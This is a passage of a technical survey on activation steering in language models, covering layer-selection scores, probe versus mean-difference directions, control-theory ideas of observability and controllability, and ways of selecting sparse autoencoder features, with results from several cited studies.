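Steering at layer 23, the better layer, also disturbed the model more. Billa divides the steering effect by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts and reports ratios of 0.837 at layer 23 and 0.094 at layer 13, which imply divergences of about 0.29 and 0.06 nats. The divergence at layer 23 is almost three times the limit of 0.1 that Gupta and Gupta set on their own test sentences, so a developer with a similar limit would have to steer more gently there. The profile helps to choose a layer, but the steering strength has to be tested separately.

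### How much the profile adds to steering late

In Gemma-2-2B, both logit-lens accuracy and the effect of steering are near zero in the early layers and high in the late ones, so any quantity that grows with depth would correlate with steering success. Across the 130 combinations of five tasks and 26 layers, the rank correlation between accuracy and steering effect was 0.78. After Billa controlled for the layer number, the correlation was 0.51. Part of that drop may come from the change of statistic, because the second figure is a Pearson correlation. For geography alone, the layer-controlled correlation was 0.37 and no longer statistically significant.

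Even 0.51 may be too high, because the correction removes only a linear effect of depth, whereas both quantities stay flat through most of the layers and then climb. Neighbouring layers also share most of their contents, so the 130 points amount to far fewer independent observations.

A more practical check is to compare the profile with a rule that needs no measurement. Billa includes one that always steers at the second-to-last layer (layer 24). The table gives the increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. These runs are separate from those in the arithmetic example, and their effect sizes differ.

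| Task | Best of all layers | Layer chosen by the profile | Always layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Word transformation | 24.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Analogy | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Arithmetic | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| Geography | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

The profile identifies the best layer or one nearly as good on all five tasks, but the fixed rule also does so on three of them. Most of the advantage over steering at the middle layer therefore comes from steering at a late layer.

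The correlation across concepts indicates whether steering is likely to work at any layer at all, rather than which layer to choose. Concepts with near-zero accuracy also have near-zero steering effects, which inflates the correlation. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 0.1, it was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B and between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models, with 9 to 14 concepts in each. In Gemma-2-2B, all eight concepts that scored below 0.05 and had a measured effect gained less than 1 percentage point. Of the 12 that scored above 0.1, five gained less than 4 points. A low score is thus a good reason to give up on mean-difference steering for these tasks, but a high score is a weaker reason to expect success.

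Steering failed on the task of telling whether a number is even or odd, moving the probability by less than 1 point despite a peak accuracy of 0.27. When Billa passed the steering vector through the output layer, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than "odd". The model could produce the answer, but the steering vector, a mean difference, did not point to it.

The high correlation also depends on the matched prompts. When Billa compared tasks that differed in their format and number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. Concepts that developers care about usually differ in these ways, so comparing scores between concepts makes little sense. Comparing layers for the same concept avoids this problem.

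The most serious limitation is that logit-lens accuracy requires a single correct next token, so it is undefined for behaviors such as sycophancy or making up facts. Billa did steer refusal in a small Llama model, but chose the layer using a different measure, how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. Steering worked in that experiment, and the separation was already 98.8% at the middle layer.

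Results on Sarvam-30B give some reason to doubt that the rule of steering where the output layer can read the concept applies to refusal. Kompella and Mahajan found that the model writes its refusal into the residual stream in the last few layers. Yet steering worked best between layers 5 and 10, and steering along the direction that separated refusals from compliant answers changed at most one response in five. Similarly, Itai and colleagues found the useful effects on abstention in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. A plausible reason is that replacing one answer with another can rely on the direct route to the output, while changing how a model handles a request requires further processing in the later layers.

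### How far apart the examples are

The discriminability index d′ does not need a correct token. It uses the same contrasting examples that produce the steering vector, and asks how cleanly the two groups separate along that vector. Hundia and colleagues first give every activation a a position on the line through the two group averages:

κ(a) = 2(a − μ)·v / ‖v‖²,

where v is the mean difference and μ is the midpoint between the averages. The average positive example then sits at +1 and the average negative example at −1. The index divides the distance between the averages by the typical spread within a group:

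d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½(var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻))).

The numerator is always 2, so a typical spread of 0.65 gives a d′ of about 3.1. Computing the index at every layer requires no further runs of the model.

Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model with 8 or 9 billion weights. They steered only at the layer with the highest d′, which took 5 runs, or at the top three, which took 15. They then compared the gain with the best result of the full 110-run search. In the multiple-choice tests, they took the steering vector from the activation at the answer letter.

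Open-ended text has no such letter, so the group had each model write answers under opposite instructions, for example to flatter the user or to be honest, and tried three ways of collecting the activations. Another language model scored the steered answers, and the group discarded settings that made too many of them incoherent. The table shows the median share of the best gain that each shortcut recovered.

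| Test and source of the activations | Top layer (%) | Best of top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83 | 97 |
| Open-ended, average over the response | 89 | 100 |
| Open-ended, last token of the prompt | 80 | 99 |
| Open-ended, last token of the response | 33 | 90 |

Selecting layers by d′ therefore also works for open-ended generation, which is the more realistic test. But the medians hide some cases where it did badly. For hallucination in Llama, with activations from the end of the prompt, the top three layers by d′ reached a score of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best layer reached 0.97.

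The index d′ is useful only for comparing layers within one set-up. It reached 29.3 for activations at the end of the prompt and at most 6.9 for activations averaged over the response, but the response averages led to a better choice of a single layer. The opposite instructions are still in the context at the end of the prompt, which may make the two groups easy to separate for reasons that have little to do with steering.

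The same geometry did not reliably predict individual outcomes. Hundia and colleagues checked whether the sign of κ for a steered answer matched whether that answer showed the behaviour. It matched almost perfectly in multiple choice for the three behaviours with a high d′, but agreement was mostly near chance in open-ended text, even where d′ had picked a good layer. A score that ranks layers over a whole dataset can therefore be useless for predicting the outcome of a single request.

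The study did not compare layers chosen using d′ with randomly chosen layers, so it is unclear how much of the 90 to 100% comes from d′ itself. Trying three layers at five strengths each gives any method several chances to find a good setting, and the search had already excluded the first ten layers.

### Whether the examples agree on a direction

Two sets of examples can be far apart on average even though individual pairs differ in conflicting directions. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measure this agreement at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write. They call it prompt-boundary alignment. For each of 20 concepts, they combined five pairs of opposite instructions with 100 questions, which gives N = 500 difference vectors per layer. They scaled each difference to length one and averaged the cosine similarity over all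 pairs of differences:

A(ℓ) = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σ v̂ᵢ·v̂ⱼ, summed over all i < j.

A value of 1 means that every example implies the same direction. The end of the prompt was used only to choose the layer. The steering vector came from activations averaged over the response, because this steered the model better.

Robertson and colleagues used the score to narrow the choice of layers, then made the final choice by trial. An optimiser had 50 trials to find the best combination of layer and strength, and a language model rated the outputs for both the concept and coherence. With all layers available, the search took 13.7 trials on average to come within 5% of its best result. With only the 15 layers with the highest alignment, it took 8.2. The average reduction across two Gemma models and a Llama model was 39.8%. The quality of the best intervention changed by only 0.16 points out of 100 on average,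 which is more informative than the speedup because any search gets faster with fewer options. In the smallest model, though, 15 layers is more than half of the total.

The restriction noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. In most of these cases, alignment at the end of the prompt and alignment during the response followed different patterns across layers. A developer can check for this before steering and widen the search if the patterns differ.

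Robertson and colleagues use a ratio to estimate how well a concept can be steered at its best layer, which alignment does not measure either. They divide the agreement among differences that share a question by the agreement among all differences. A high ratio means that the direction shifts from one question to the next, so a single average vector is a compromise. The ratio correlated at −0.46 with the best quality the search found. When a concept's ratio is high, searching more layers may not help much.

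### TopoSteer and the case for spread-out examples

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, favour nearly the opposite property. Their method, TopoSteer, also starts from the difference vector of each pair of examples, after rescaling every coordinate so that layers are comparable. It treats these vectors as points and finds the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight links between points that joins them all. The score of a layer is the total length of the tree:

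s(ℓ) = Σ w(e), summed over all links e, where w(e) is the length of a link.

This length is a standard topological summary of the distances at which separate clusters of points merge. Shifting all the points by the same amount does not change it, so a high score indicates that the examples vary a lot around their average, whatever that average is.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that this can reverse the ranking that separation gives. Keep the two group averages and the rescaling fixed, and multiply the variation between examples by σ. The tree becomes σ times as long, while the discriminability score

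D = B / (B + σ²W)

falls, where B is the separation between the groups and W is the variation within them. D is a close relative of d′. For two groups of equal size and the same activations, D = d′²/(d′² + 4), so both put the layers in the same order. The theorem establishes that the two approaches can disagree. Which of them finds better layers is an empirical question, and the paper offers no comparable proof that more spread makes steering more effective.

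The experiments covered six yes-or-no persona tasks, such as conscientiousness, at one steering strength. The table shows the average probability of the target answer, in per cent, when a single layer is steered. The random layer was chosen from the middle third of the model's layers. LayerNavigator is an earlier method that adds D to a measure of how closely the individual differences align with the steering direction.

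| Model | Unsteered | Random | D alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 |

TopoSteer beat the random layer in all five models, but by more than 1 point only in the two Llama models. D alone beat the random layer in only two of the five. The work on d′ lacks this comparison. The results are not encouraging for separation as a criterion for choosing a layer, although Hundia and colleagues, unlike Nguyen and colleagues, tuned the steering strength at each layer.

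Nguyen and colleagues also steered at two and three layers at once, which gives 15 comparisons with LayerNavigator. They report ten wins for TopoSteer, but that count uses the better of two versions of the score in each comparison. The main version won seven, lost seven and tied one. The second version, which ignores the lengths of the differences, produced the largest gains, all in Qwen-3B. It ranked that model's last layer first on all six tasks, so always steering at the last layer would have meant the same choice without any topology.

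Trial runs are still a strong alternative to geometric scores for choosing layers. Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, which learns from trial runs which layers to steer for each input. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3%, against 78.9% for TopoSteer, and took 15.9 minutes for all six tasks instead of 8.4. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to each input. But when a full set of trials takes only a few more minutes, a developer has little reason to base the final choice on a geometric score. The scores are more useful for shortening the list of layers to try when each trial involves generating and judging long answers.

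## Why the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best for changing it

After choosing a layer, a developer has to choose which direction to add there. Often someone has already trained a linear probe to detect the concept. The probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, so it has the same shape as a steering vector and can be used as one. But it may not be the best direction for steering, because a good detector has to ignore noise, while a good steering vector has to change the activation the way the concept does.

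### The Fisher discriminant and the mean difference

A linear probe gives an activation h the score w·h. The discriminability index d′, used above to choose layers, also measures how well any direction w separates the two groups:

d′(w) = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw).

Here Δμ is the mean difference, and Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. To find the best direction, take the logarithm of d′ and set its gradient to zero:

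Δμ / (w·Δμ) = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

Both denominators are numbers, so Σw must be proportional to Δμ. This gives w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, the Fisher discriminant. If the coordinates vary independently, it divides each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's within-class variance.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with a mean difference of (1, 1) between classes and within-class variances of 9 and 1. The discriminant is then (1/9, 1), which gives little weight to the noisy first coordinate. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

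- Along the discriminant, the group averages are 1.11 apart and the spread is 1.05. This gives a d′ of 1.05 and an AUROC of 0.77.
- Along the mean difference, the averages are 2 apart but the spread is 3.16. This gives a d′ of 0.63 and an AUROC of 0.67.

When steering, a step of length 1 along the discriminant moves the activation only 0.78 along the mean difference, because the cosine between the two directions is 0.78. The step changes the second coordinate nine times as much as the first, whereas the concept changes both equally. If the later layers respond to movement along the mean difference, the discriminant steers less effectively than the mean difference, even though it detects the concept better. That assumption about the model can be false. If the later layers used only the second coordinate, the discriminant would steer better.

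Correlated noise can make the two directions differ even more. Suppose one coordinate contains the concept plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. This gives a large weight to a coordinate that holds no information about the concept, so steering along the probe's direction would change that coordinate unnecessarily.

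Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem when they interpret classifiers. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* treats classifier weights as a backward model, which extracts a signal from data. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix to get a forward model, which describes how the signal appears in the data. In the two-coordinate example, multiplying (1/9, 1) by the variances 9 and 1 gives back (1, 1), the mean difference.

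*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a probe to an activation as a type mismatch, because a probe is a function that turns activations into scores, not a change to an activation. Adding the probe's weight vector w is the shortest step that raises the score by a given amount, but another step may do so with less effect on the model's predictions. For small steps, the direction that changes the predictions least for a given increase in score is F⁻¹w, where F is the Fisher information matrix used to match random-direction controls. The paper's method, dual steering, follows this direction in many small steps, recomputing F each time.

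Park and colleagues tried dual steering on Gemma-3-4B with a sentence ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", using a probe for third-person verbs. Adding the probe shifted much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering shifted probability from "maintain" to "maintains". The theory assumes that the probe stays accurate as the activation moves away from its training data, which they call a stringent requirement. They tested the method only on the final representation, just before the output layer, whereas most steering happens much earlier in the model.

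### Measuring both along one family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and steering along a continuous path between the discriminant and the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

When λ is small, within-class variation has its full influence on the direction. As λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference. The unit of λ is τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, which is 5 in the two-coordinate example.

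| λ | Weight on second coordinate relative to first | AUROC | Movement along the mean difference per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| τ | 2.3 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Very large | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In a real model, a probe with a moderate λ gives better results on new data than one with λ = 0. Activations have thousands of coordinates, more than the number of examples, so the estimate of Σ has no inverse.

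The study tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The truthfulness probe classified answers as true or false, and the steering effect was the change in the difference between the log-likelihoods of the true answer and the most likely false one. The sentiment probe classified restaurant and business reviews as positive or negative, and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of positive versus negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

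For each model and concept, Sadeghi and Becker built 14 directions from half of the data and measured their AUROC on the other half. They then steered the model with each direction at six strengths and interpolated the effects to the same KL divergence on neutral sentences. They set this divergence to the value that the mean-difference direction produced at a fixed, small strength.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering was best between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The gap is clearest in Gemma. Its mean difference steers the model well but barely detects truthfulness (an AUROC of 0.60), so someone screening steering vectors by AUROC would have rejected it.

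Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of 14. The best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer the model in the intended direction. In 55 of the 60 combinations, the best directions for the two tasks did not overlap, even after allowing for measurement error. The 60 results come from only three models and are far from independent.

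The sweep also shows that probe accuracy can be a poor guide to which layer to steer. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the best probe had nearly the same AUROC at layer 10 (0.946) and layer 28 (0.937). But the effect of steering with the mean difference fell from 0.455 nats at layer 10 to 0.011 at layer 28, even though layer 28 had the larger budget.

### How much steering a good probe loses

For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference at the same budget. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (99 to 111%), and the best direction between the two was 27 to 56% stronger than the mean difference.

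A simple calculation explains most of the truthfulness result. If only the part of the push along the mean difference affects behaviour, a direction's relative effect is its cosine with the mean difference multiplied by how much stronger a push the budget allows. At the probe end of the path, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46 and the allowed push was only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, so the predicted effect was weaker than that of the mean difference. Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of at least 0.91 in every case. The predictions were too low for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen and for both concepts in Gemma, so the rest of the push must sometimes help too.

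The difference between the concepts was less reliable. In the main experiment, the sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. The truthfulness prompts included an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control in which detection and steering used matching texts. The table gives the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ, as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

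| Model | Truthfulness, original texts | Truthfulness, matched texts | Sentiment, original texts | Sentiment, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 21 | 29 | 76 | 22 |
| Qwen | 25 | 19 | 79 | 34 |
| Gemma | 64 | 130 | 100 | 54 |

With matched texts, sentiment looks much more like truthfulness. The advantage of the in-between directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. In LLaMA, the best sentiment probe also moved to 32τ, so the 22% no longer describes the best detector. For truthfulness in Gemma, the advantage grew, mainly because the mean difference lost two-thirds of its effect without the instruction. Even there, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

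The order of the two optima is thus well supported, but the size of the loss depends on the prompts and the concept. In the abstention experiments, where the probe also served as a gate, steering with the probe direction worked almost as well as steering with the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma. The mean difference is a sensible default for developers, and directions between 10τ and 100τ are worth a few trials. Those trials have to measure steering on prompts like the ones the model will receive, because AUROC cannot be used to rank the candidates.

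### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

A developer who has a direction for one model may want to reuse it in another. The two models' activations have different coordinates, so Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between them on neutral text. A steering vector δ is a movement, and it goes forward through the map from model A to model B:

δ_B = M(A→B) δ_A.

A probe needs the reverse map. To score an activation from B with A's probe, one first translates the activation into A's coordinates and then applies the probe. This is equivalent to using the weights

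w_B = M(B→A)ᵀ w_A.

Across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, and kept less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. Probes transferred into Gemma with the steering rule, which is the wrong rule for probes, kept at most 17% of their performance.

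The comparison somewhat overstates how much performance the probes retained, because AUROC has a ceiling. A probe can lose a third of its d′ and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. Probes retained more in 9 of the 12 cases when measured by d′. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Similarity between vectors was also no substitute for testing their effects. The sentiment directions transferred into Gemma had a cosine of about zero or below with Gemma's own mean difference, but still achieved 70% of its effect.

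### Observability and controllability

So far, the question has been which direction to use for a concept that a developer can both detect and change. Some concepts may be detectable without any direction that changes them. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulating machines and processes, has long separated the two properties. In a linear system, the state x develops under an input u, and a sensor gives a reading y:

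x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t).

The system is observable if the readings over time determine the state, and controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it to any state. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) gives the standard tests for a state with N coordinates. The system is controllable if the matrix with blocks B, AB, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B has rank N, and observable if the matrix with blocks C, CA, …, CAᴺ⁻¹ has rank N.

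Being able to work out a system's state from measurements doesn't guarantee being able to control it. Suppose the state has two coordinates, and at each step the first shrinks to 90% of its value and the second to 50%. The sensor reads their sum, and the input acts only on the first. Two successive readings are enough to work out both coordinates, but no input affects the second.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts these ideas to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A feature is observable at a layer if a single function can recover its value from the activations for every input. It is controllable if a single rule for editing that layer can bring the resulting behaviour into a target range for every input. In practice, a feature can be more or less observable and more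 or less controllable.

Transformers are not linear systems, so researchers cannot use a rank test to determine whether a behaviour is controllable and have to estimate it from trials. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) calculate how many samples this takes when users control a model through prompts. If outputs fall into ten categories, a tester who samples 104 runs from one starting prompt can be 95% confident of having seen every category that occurs at least 5% of the time. Controllability requires the categories to be reachable from every starting prompt. This is much harder to satisfy, and Cheng and colleagues found that it often failed even on simple tasks.

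### Decodable signals that did not control behaviour

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for such a gap in Gemma 3 4B. They started from the finding that human gamblers take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is still open ("on paper") or settled. They wrote matched pairs of prompts that differed in this respect and used 756 pairs to compute a direction, the mean difference in activations at layer 18. On another 756 pairs, the settled version scored higher along this direction 91.1% of the time.

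They then added the direction at the last token of 648 prompts that asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The average wager rose slightly in both cases, by 7 to 15 francs for pushes towards "settled" and by 12 for the push towards "open", although the two should have had opposite effects if the direction controlled risk-taking. The median change was zero at every strength, for both wagers and risk levels. In the natural variation, too, pairs that differed more along the direction did not differ more in their wagers (a correlation of 0.07).

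Steering along the direction had some effect when the model had to label each situation as settled or open. A strong push raised the share of "settled" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and the opposite push lowered it to 12.0%. However, this test used a slightly different version of the direction, and some of its prompts contained the instruction twice. Walsh and Barkett think the most likely explanation is that the model represents whether the account is settled but does not use this when it picks a number. They tried only one layer, one token position and one direction, so steering elsewhere might still work. Using a probe to steer can't explain the failure, because the direction was already a mean difference.

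*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test by trying several kinds of direction. The group trained a model with only 3 million weights to solve arithmetic puzzles by combining numbers to reach a target, with the option of backtracking. By the end of the solution, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be correct. The group steered with probe directions, mean differences and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely, at many sites and strengths. None improved the answers consistently. In one comparison on 256 puzzles, the mean difference corrected five answers and spoiled four, while the optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three. This is plausibly because the right move differs from puzzle to puzzle, whereas a fixed vector pushes the model the same way in all of them.

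In one robot model, accurately detecting a concept did not lead to successful steering. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that predicted how much of a task remained from the activations of π0.5, a widely used robot model, with an R² of 0.95. Editing the first layer to raise the probe's estimate of progress did not change the readings at later layers or make the robot's actions resemble those from later in the task. The researchers tested steering at only that layer, on five demonstrations.

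Buurmeijer and colleagues also steered π0.5 along probe directions, with an edit just large enough to bring the probe's reading into the target range. Such an edit guarantees only the probe's reading, so they also measured the robot's behaviour. The share of attempts in which the robot picked up a full coffee mug by its handle, rather than with a finger in the coffee, rose from 14% to 74%. When they changed the prompt instead, the share was 46%.

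## Choosing sparse autoencoder features to change

Probes and mean differences need labelled examples of each concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of directions at once, many with a written description. A developer who wants a model to talk about cake could look for a feature labelled "cake" and increase its activation. This works only if a feature that people can easily describe is also a good one to change.

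An SAE approximates an activation h as a sum,

h ≈ b + Σ zⱼdⱼ,

where zⱼ is the value of feature j, dⱼ is a fixed vector called its decoder direction, and b is a constant. Steering with feature j adds a multiple of dⱼ to h, and ablating it subtracts zⱼdⱼ. Both edits can leave the rest of h alone, which keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the model.

People usually describe a feature by reading the texts on which its activation zⱼ is highest, so the description covers what activates the feature. The effect of an intervention depends on the feature's decoder direction dⱼ and how later layers use it, and the description may not help predict that effect.

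### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs to test this. They combined three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B) with five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. Each SAE received two scores:

- For interpretability, a language model described a feature from example texts and then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions.
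- For steering, the group took 100 features from each SAE and steered with them while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

The more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. This corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.298, which is the share of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE steered better minus the share in which it steered worse. The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and slightly negative in the two least sparse groups, though each sparsity group contained only 15 SAEs.

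These comparisons are between whole SAEs. A developer choosing a feature needs to know whether the best-described features within a single SAE are the best ones to steer with, and these comparisons do not show that.

### Features that detect a word and features that produce it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied individual features. They applied the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction, listed the 20 tokens with the highest logits, and computed two scores from this list.

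The input score measures whether the feature detects those tokens. It takes the token where the feature has its highest value from each of up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. The score is the fraction of these tokens that are on the list.

The output score measures whether the feature produces them. The researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They find the highest-ranked token from the list and compute

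P = (1 − r/V)·p,

where r is the token's rank among all V tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability. The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it.

One feature's list consisted of variants of "primary". The feature also responded strongly to that word, with an input score of 0.82, so "primary" would be an accurate label. But its output score was about 0.000005. Moderate steering did not produce the word, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". Another feature's list consisted of variants of "hair", but its input score was 0 and its output score was 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Searching for features by the words that activate them would have found the first feature and missed the second.

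Few of the 6,800 features chosen at random from two Gemma models had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones. Even features that scored high on both tended to produce a word that follows the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, steering with a "contact" feature filled the text with "lenses".

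Removing features with low output scores raised the number of listed tokens in the steered text from about 0.5 to more than 1. That test is partly circular, because the output score uses the same list. A better test is AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that uses the three ratings described above. On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The twofold to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to AxBench's published results for SAEs, which their own unfiltered run already exceeded.

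The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the competing methods had to steer towards every concept. The higher average doesn't help a developer who needs one of the missing concepts. Prompting scored about 1.07 on the same benchmark, although *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

The output score takes only one run of the model per feature to compute and needs no examples of the concept. However, like logit-lens accuracy, it is hard to use for behaviours such as sycophancy, which no list of tokens can express.

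### Interpretability after feature selection

Wang and colleagues suspected that features with little influence on the output were obscuring the relationship between interpretability and steering. They therefore selected features by how much they change the model's confidence, which does not require a list of tokens. For the k most likely next tokens, they define

C = −(1/k) Σ log p,

where a lower value means that the model is more confident. They amplified one feature at a time and ranked features by the size of the change in C, in either direction. They then divided the ranking into tiers, steered with features from different tiers and kept the best set for each SAE. The table shows the average steering scores, which can range from 0 to 2.

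| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both kinds of selection help a lot. Judging by the averages, selecting by confidence is about 30% better than selecting by output score, less than the 52.5% the paper reports. Some of this advantage may come from using steering results to choose the tier.

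The group then compared each SAE's interpretability with its percentage improvement from feature selection. Kendall's τ was −0.069, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07, so a developer cannot use interpretability to predict which SAEs will benefit most from selection. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the most effective features. The measurement does not quite support this conclusion, because it covers only the improvement. An SAE's final score is its original score multiplied by its improvement, so if interpretability is related to the original score, it may well still be related to the final score.

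### Why observed activations do not determine an intervention's effect

Many researchers choose features by a different route. They run the model on ordinary prompts and look for features whose values rise and fall with the behaviour, using correlations, differences between averages or probes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such evidence does not in general determine what an intervention will do. (This is a different Guo from the one who led the unlearning experiments on athletes.)

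Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the second is zero on every prompt in the dataset. Three models compute their output F from it in different ways:

- F(x) = x₁
- F(x) = x₁ + 5x₂
- F(x) = x₁ − 5x₂

All three models give identical outputs on these prompts. If a feature's value is the activation's projection on its decoder direction, (0.6, 0.8), that value would correlate perfectly with the output in each model. Yet adding the direction once changes the output by 0.6 in the first model, 4.6 in the second and −3.4 in the third. No statistic calculated from the observed activations and outputs can distinguish the three models.

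The general proof uses the same idea. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between the observed activations, and let x₁ now stand for one of those activations. Choose any vector ζ perpendicular to V and define

F′(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁).

The added term is zero on every observed activation, so F′ and F fit the data equally well. But the average effect of adding Δ differs between them by ζ·Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average edit. If any part of Δ̄ lies outside V, we can choose ζ to make the average effect under F′ any size, positive or negative.

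In the experiments, about 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside V, largely because the groups of prompts were small. Eleven prompts span at most ten dimensions, while the activations have thousands, so a larger dataset would cover more of the edit. The theorem also allows for any smooth function F, whereas a developer has one particular model and, with access to its weights, can compute how the output responds to movement in any direction.

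### Estimating the effect from gradients

The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes as each coordinate of the activation H changes. For an edit Δ(H), which may differ between prompts, Guo and colleagues define the intervention's attribution as

α = average over prompts of Δ(H)·∇F(H).

This estimate is the effect the intervention would have if the output changed linearly with the edit. For ablation, the edit at each token is −zⱼdⱼ, so the estimate for one prompt is −Σ zⱼ(dⱼ·∇F), summed over tokens. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives ∇F at every token. The same gradients apply to every feature at that layer, so a developer can estimate the effects of thousands of ablations without performing any. This method is attribution patching applied to SAE features.

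In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method for measuring feature importance selected 39 features for this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient estimates of the change in standardised log-probability for these two edits were 0.012 and 0.224, close to the measured 0.015 and 0.201. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it is only an illustration.

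### Why a probe's prediction differs from the gradient estimate

A correlation has no natural unit of effect. To compare it with an intervention, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe that predicts the output from the feature's score at the last token, meaning the dot product of the activation and dⱼ. They multiply the probe's slope by the average change that the intervention makes to this score, and call the result the probe-implied change, ρ. It differs from the gradient estimate by exactly three terms:

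ρ − α = s + c − e.

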